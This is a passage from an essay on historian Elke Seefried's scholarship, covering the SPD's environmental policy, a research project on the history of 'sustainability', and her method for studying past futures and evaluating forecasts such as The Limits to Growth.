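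The economic crisis of 1974–75 made this language harder to use, since some now saw environmental policy as a brake on growth. In the 1980s the party responded with its "Work and Environment" programme. Felix Lieb, who studied the SPD's environmental policy in association with a project Seefried led, argues that ecological modernisation won acceptance in the party because it promised new jobs as well as cleaner air and water. The party could then treat environmental protection as a source of growth.

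This history supports Seefried on the main point, since the SPD never stopped promising a better future. But Esposito's account explains a change that hers could easily play down. Around 1969 the party had hoped to steer the development of society as a whole, but by the 1980s it was promising to reconcile two aims that had come into conflict. Eppler described himself in the mid-1970s as a "value conservative". The two historians also rely on different kinds of evidence, and both kinds have limits. A party has to offer voters a future, so its programmes can show how the language of progress changed but are a poor guide to whether people believed in it. Essays by pessimistic intellectuals are an equally poor guide to what governments and engineers expected. In the later collection *Zeitenwandel*, Esposito (2017) writes of "transformations" of historical time after the boom, a word that Seefried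 could accept. Seefried has since edited a volume on political ideas of the future, *Politische Zukünfte im 20. Jahrhundert* (2022).

### Where "sustainability" came from

Seefried led a project on why "sustainability" became a guiding idea in politics, society and business, and what contradictions the word contains. It was funded by the Leibniz Association, a group of German research institutes. The project opened with a workshop in Augsburg in December 2017 and closed with a conference in Munich in October 2021, after a delay caused by the pandemic. RIFS in Potsdam, where Seefried was a fellow in 2019, organised one of the workshops with the Heinrich Böll Foundation, and the project later moved with her to Aachen. Its final report, the Institut für Zeitgeschichte's *Geschichte der Nachhaltigkeit(en)* ("History of Sustainability/Sustainabilities"), describes studies of energy policy, climate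 policy, local government, companies and Poland, as well as Seefried's own work on the history of the concept.

The word "sustainability" came from forestry. In the 1970s *The Limits to Growth* and similar British writings brought it into the environmental debate, where it at first meant a radical rejection of growth. People who wanted to balance the economy with the environment therefore used other terms, such as "qualitative growth". "Sustainable development" became common in Germany only after the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Seefried argues that it then suited politicians very well, because it implied that balance was possible without conflict and that whoever used the term was thinking of the future and of the whole world.

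Other members of the project traced what happened to the word once it was popular. Nadja Hendriks found that church groups and activists concerned with global poverty often started the local sustainability initiatives of the 1990s. People from the protest movements tended to dislike the search for consensus. Karen Froitzheim showed that German and British companies gave the term a more economic meaning. The companies acted more because of pressure from local environmental and development groups than because of green consumers. Pascal Pawlitta came to a similar conclusion about climate policy, where "sustainable development" reconciled protecting the atmosphere with economic interests but favoured the economy.

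In her comparison of energy policy, Eva Oberloskamp returns to the difference Seefried had noticed in the reception of *The Limits to Growth*. Radical critics of growth were a minority in both West Germany and Britain, but they influenced energy policy in West Germany and remained marginal in Britain, partly because British environmental groups worked more closely with parliament and used more moderate methods. Sabina Kubekė's findings on Poland are more tentative. The Institut für Zeitgeschichte presents as a hypothesis the idea that Poland's wish to join the European Union encouraged an especially economic reading of sustainability.

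These findings explain more about why the word "sustainability" succeeded than about what effects it had. The Institut für Zeitgeschichte concedes that people who used the word did not always connect it with particular decisions, but maintains that the debates could lead to action. The clearest cases are from towns and companies, where the researchers could trace who was putting pressure on whom.

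The project produced articles by Seefried and others, and Oberloskamp completed her habilitation with her study of energy. The members also planned a conference volume and several books, including one by Seefried that is meant to bring the results together. According to the Institut für Zeitgeschichte's description of the plan, *Cultural History of Sustainability*, her book will go back to the eighteenth century but concentrate on the period since the 1980s. Seefried intended to finish it by 2024, during a fellowship at the Historisches Kolleg in Munich. In the meantime, she has joined a commission on sustainability at the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of academic research.

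RWTH Aachen's list of recent publications from her chair does not include the book. It does include the article on the environment ministry, dated 2025, and a chapter on trust and the future of democracy in the Weimar National Assembly, which drew up Germany's first democratic constitution in 1919. Both subjects are close to hers, but the list does not give authors' names, so a colleague could have written either text.

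## How does she think historians should study past futures?

Seefried set out her method in *Geschichte der Zukunft*, a 2023 survey for Docupedia, an online reference work on contemporary history. She calls the subject "history of the future" and avoids the rival label "historical futures research" because it suggests a history of futures researchers alone. She wants to cover far more people, and the subject includes party programmes, science fiction novels and insurers' risk calculations.

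### Experience and expectation

The field builds on the work of the historian Reinhart Koselleck, who in the 1970s proposed two terms for how people connect past and future. The "space of experience" is the past as it lives on in the present, in events people have absorbed and can remember. The "horizon of expectation" is the future as they picture it in the present. Where children lead much the same lives as their parents, people can base most of their expectations on experience. Koselleck argued that experience and expectation diverged in Europe around 1800. Belief in the Last Judgement and in a fixed fate weakened with the Enlightenment and the political revolutions. People began to speak of "progress" and to see the future as something they could shape.

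Seefried adopts the concepts of experience and expectation but reports doubts about when the two moved apart. Sixteenth-century dynasties already tried to guard against future dangers, for instance through marriages, and the concept of risk goes back to Mediterranean sea trade in the high Middle Ages. Historians also disagree about whether experience and expectation drew closer again in the late twentieth century, after so many hopes had come true or failed. Seefried thinks that expectations grew, at least in political communication, because climate policy and sustainability concern the whole planet and the distant future. Her evidence for this is mostly what politicians and institutions said, and other people's expectations may have changed differently.

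The German historian Achim Landwehr is more radical than Koselleck. In his view, time is wholly a social construct, and past, present and future are projections that social groups make from their own presents. Seefried agrees that ideas of time vary between cultures and that several can exist side by side. But she objects that Landwehr does away with the sequence of past, present and future, and that historians need this sequence to study how people dealt with time. A forecast made in 1964 about 1980, for example, records how the future looked in 1964, not how 1980 turned out.

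Her objection is only one sentence long, and Landwehr could answer that sources still have dates even if time is a construct. But it does explain why her own method requires a sequence of earlier and later events, since she wants to show that ideas of the future had consequences.

### From an idea of the future to action

Seefried's scheme has three levels: the future as people conceived it, the way they produced and communicated it, and what they did about it.

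On the first level, Seefried asks whose future it was. She thinks historians can hardly study "the" future of a thing or a period, because different people and groups expected different things. Joachim Radkau, citing intellectuals such as Karl Jaspers, wrote that Germans lost their faith in progress after 1945. Seefried replies that historians would first have to separate the groups involved and how each produced its ideas of the future. She also asks how far ahead people looked and how much of the world they had in mind. The National Socialists, for instance, promised an eternal state in which history would in effect stop.

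She complains that historians have paid too little attention to the difference between normative and exploratory futures. Normative futures are the ones people wish for or fear, as in party programmes, utopias and visions of ruin. Exploratory futures are the ones they consider possible or probable. A forecast is an exploratory future stated concretely and exactly, such as "energy use will double by 1985". The West German parliament's four energy scenarios were not forecasts in this sense.

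The difference affects how a historian reads a source. A party programme is meant to win support and set an agenda, so treating it as a failed prediction would miss its purpose. The essays in Seefried's *Politische Zukünfte im 20. Jahrhundert* show the liberals, the Social Democrats and political Catholicism in the 1920s competing with the revolutionary futures of the National Socialists and communists. The democratic parties had to answer opponents who promised eternity, and the Social Democrats, now in government, also had to adjust their language of revolution.

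The second level covers methods, media and power. An anonymous survey of East Germans' hopes in 1990 is produced differently from a novel, and a historian has to know how each was produced before using it as evidence. Seefried also asks who could speak publicly about the future, since dictatorships allowed this only within narrow limits. People can also use talk of the future against political opponents. Historians of the Weimar Republic have argued that its enemies partly constructed its "crisis" to discredit democracy and make room for radical alternatives. People also manage their own expectations. Bernhard Gotto, who studied disappointment in West German democracy, found that disappointment seldom made people radical or resigned. They usually learned to promise less or to allow more time.

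On the third level, Seefried distinguishes four kinds of action. Planning comes mainly from governments and administrations. Social imagination comes from below, from movements and citizens' groups that design a different future and sometimes try to live it immediately, as the protesters of 1968 did. Precaution is meant to prevent a feared future. It turns vague dangers into risks that people can calculate, and it gained importance from the 1880s as states grew and took more advice from experts. Preservation keeps what already exists, as nature conservationists do and as UNESCO does with its world heritage sites.

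Her main example is *The Limits to Growth*, which described a feared future for the whole world up to 2100 and presented its model's results with the word "collapse" and a memorable graph of plunging curves. The responses to it covered all four kinds of action. Environmental policy was largely precaution, the protection of nature was preservation, the Club of Rome wanted planning on a world scale, and Edward Goldsmith imagined small self-sufficient communities. Seefried says that the borders between the four have blurred since the 1970s.

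The distinctions on the first level are also less clear in practice. Seefried calls the study a "warning forecast", but she also says that its several computer runs worked as scenarios. It was both normative, because its authors feared the outcome, and exploratory, because they calculated it. A historian would have trouble sorting this study into just one of her categories, so they are most useful as questions to ask about a source.

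For Seefried, an influential forecast such as *The Limits to Growth* brings together the assumptions of its time, in this case trust in computers and new doubts about growth. It is harder to establish how widely people shared those assumptions, and she counts this among the field's important problems in her foreword to *2000 Revisited* (2020), a volume on past visions of the year 2000 edited by Dobroć and Rothenhäusler. Millions of people bought *The Limits to Growth*, but sales figures don't show how many of them believed it.

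### Can historians check whether a forecast came true?

Seefried says that historians cannot test past forecasts against what later happened, and gives two reasons in the case of *The Limits to Growth*. The model was run several times and produced more than one future. More importantly, politicians and environmental movements reacted to the book and so changed what followed. Drawing on the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, she extends the second reason to every forecast that people communicate. If experts predict a shortage, people may rush to buy and so cause one. A warning can also move people to prevent what it predicts. In one passage Seefried describes a self-fulfilling prophecy as a plausible and desirable future, but the example of panic buying shows that people can also bring about a future nobody wants.

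A public reaction to a forecast doesn't necessarily change the outcome much. The feedback is strong when the people who hear a forecast can quickly cause or prevent what it describes, as with the panic buying. Economic forecasts also produce a good deal of feedback, because governments and firms adjust to them. The feedback is weak when people can do little about the forecast's subject, such as rain, or when few people hear the forecast. The public could not react to East Germany's secret forecasts, for example, although officials could.

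*2000 Revisited* contains a good example of weak feedback. Dobroć and Rothenhäusler open their introduction with a West German television film from February 1972 about a day in the life of a "Herr B." in October 2000. He has an artificial heart and expects to retire at 50. The editors find that the film correctly predicted long commutes on trains running at 300 kilometres an hour and the everyday use of antidepressants. It missed e-mail, mobile phones and home computers, and Herr B. gets his newspaper by fax. It is hard to see how one broadcast could have caused any of these outcomes, so checking the film against them seems fair. Seefried's argument is stronger for the film's closing plea to stop the destruction of the environment.

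In her foreword to the same volume, Seefried lists the impossibility of evaluating forecasts among the important points in this introduction. The editors do agree with her on the most important point, that the film reveals more about 1972 than about the decades since.

It also helps to know whether a forecast made its own outcome more or less likely. If RAND's forecast of flights to Mars by 2000 had any effect, it probably encouraged spending on space travel, so feedback cannot explain why the forecast failed. By the same logic, a warning that comes true although people tried to prevent it is a clear success. Hopeful forecasts that succeed and warnings that fail are harder to judge. When a warning fails, either the forecaster was wrong or the warning worked. Seefried (2017), in *Zukünfte. Eine kurze Geschichte der Zukunftsforschung seit 1945*, reports that most of the RAND panel also thought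 it possible in the long run to feed information directly into the brain, a forecast that nobody can ever record as a miss because it has no date.

Historians can partly check even *The Limits to Growth*. Petschow, Kern and Hofmann (2022), in *Grenzen des Wachstums*, write that its detailed calculations of how long resources would last have not proved correct so far. They attribute this partly to innovation and substitution in response to prices, which Beckerman had criticised the model for leaving out. To the extent that the calculations failed because of prices rather than readers' reactions to the book, a historian can say that they were wrong and why. Historians cannot yet check the global collapse in this way, because the book's hundred-year period for it has not ended.

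People who admire the study can also doubt that the feedback was strong. In the introduction to *Dennis Meadows on the 50th anniversary of the publication of The Limits to Growth*, an interview with one of the book's authors, Heinberg blames powerful people with an interest in economic growth for rejecting the book, and he believes the results are now beginning to show. If he is right about the rejection, the warning did little to change what the model described, which makes the model easier for later generations to judge. Seefried's evidence for a strong effect comes from environmental policy and movements in Germany and Europe, while the model covered the population and industry of the whole world. Seefried and Heinberg could both be right, since governments can pass laws against pollution and still pursue growth.

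*Erfolgreiche Prognosen von Gestern* ("Successful Forecasts of Yesterday", 2010), by the Horx Zukunftsinstitut, a commercial institute for trend research, describes a branch of forecasting that evaluates past forecasts. Its practitioners examine who was right or wrong, when, and against what intellectual and social background. The institute admits that this work faces considerable problems of method. It also has an interest in showing that forecasting works, and a fair assessment has to include the failures. Still, it is reasonable to examine who was right, because if nobody may ever check a forecast, forecasters can excuse any mistake by pointing to the public's reaction.

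Seefried sometimes needs to evaluate past forecasts herself. In her survey, she mentions that economists became disillusioned in the 1970s because their growth forecasts no longer came true. That explanation depends on comparing forecasts with results, so her claim that historians "cannot" evaluate past forecasts is too strong. A forecast's effect on events is one cause among others, and historians can try to estimate its size, much as she does when she traces the influence of *The Limits to Growth*.

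Her better reason for putting accuracy second comes from Lucian Hölscher, a student of Koselleck. He wanted historians to study past hopes from the viewpoint of the time when people held them, without treating them as failures from the start. German socialists around 1900 did not know what would become of their revolution. A historian who begins with the outcome will find it hard to understand why they acted as they did, whether or not anyone can score their forecasts.

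### What the history of the future is for

In the 2017 lecture, Seefried said past futures are worth studying because they reveal the experiences and ideas of order of the people who held them, and because they influenced what happened next. She added that the more modest view futures researchers reached after 1970 now underlies how people in general think about the future.

Three years later, in the foreword to Dobroć and Rothenhäusler's volume, she linked the growing interest in the subject to a need for orientation amid globalisation, migration, the euro crisis and Brexit. She considered rapid scientific and technical change, whose promise and problems people had to keep reassessing, at least as important. The volume brings historians together with specialists in technology assessment, who study the likely consequences of new technologies and advise on them. Seefried wrote that people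 can learn from both fields when they shape their futures, and she wanted the two to keep working together.

Seefried did not spell out the lessons in the foreword, but her survey contains some material for them, especially its account of how forecasters changed after the 1970s. Part of their work developed into "foresight", a long-term strategic process that relies on dialogue with the people affected by decisions. She presents this as a learning process, which suggests approval, but does not turn it into advice for governments.

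Seefried thinks historians can learn from futures researchers, above all how to tell different kinds of futures apart. But she warns historians against adopting recent social theories as ready-made explanations. For instance, social scientists and futures researchers of the 1970s and 1980s described a "change in values" and projected it back onto the 1960s. She wants historians to treat such theories as sources from the time when they were written.

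Her few remarks on present-day politics are cautious. She connects the boom in her field with digitalisation, climate change and young people's demands that politicians consider future generations. She sees a new belief in international politics that people can plan the future, with climate change as the most urgent task. The technocratic steering once typical of Europe seems to her to have reappeared in China. She adds that historians have yet to test her account of the most recent decades thoroughly, particularly by comparing European countries.
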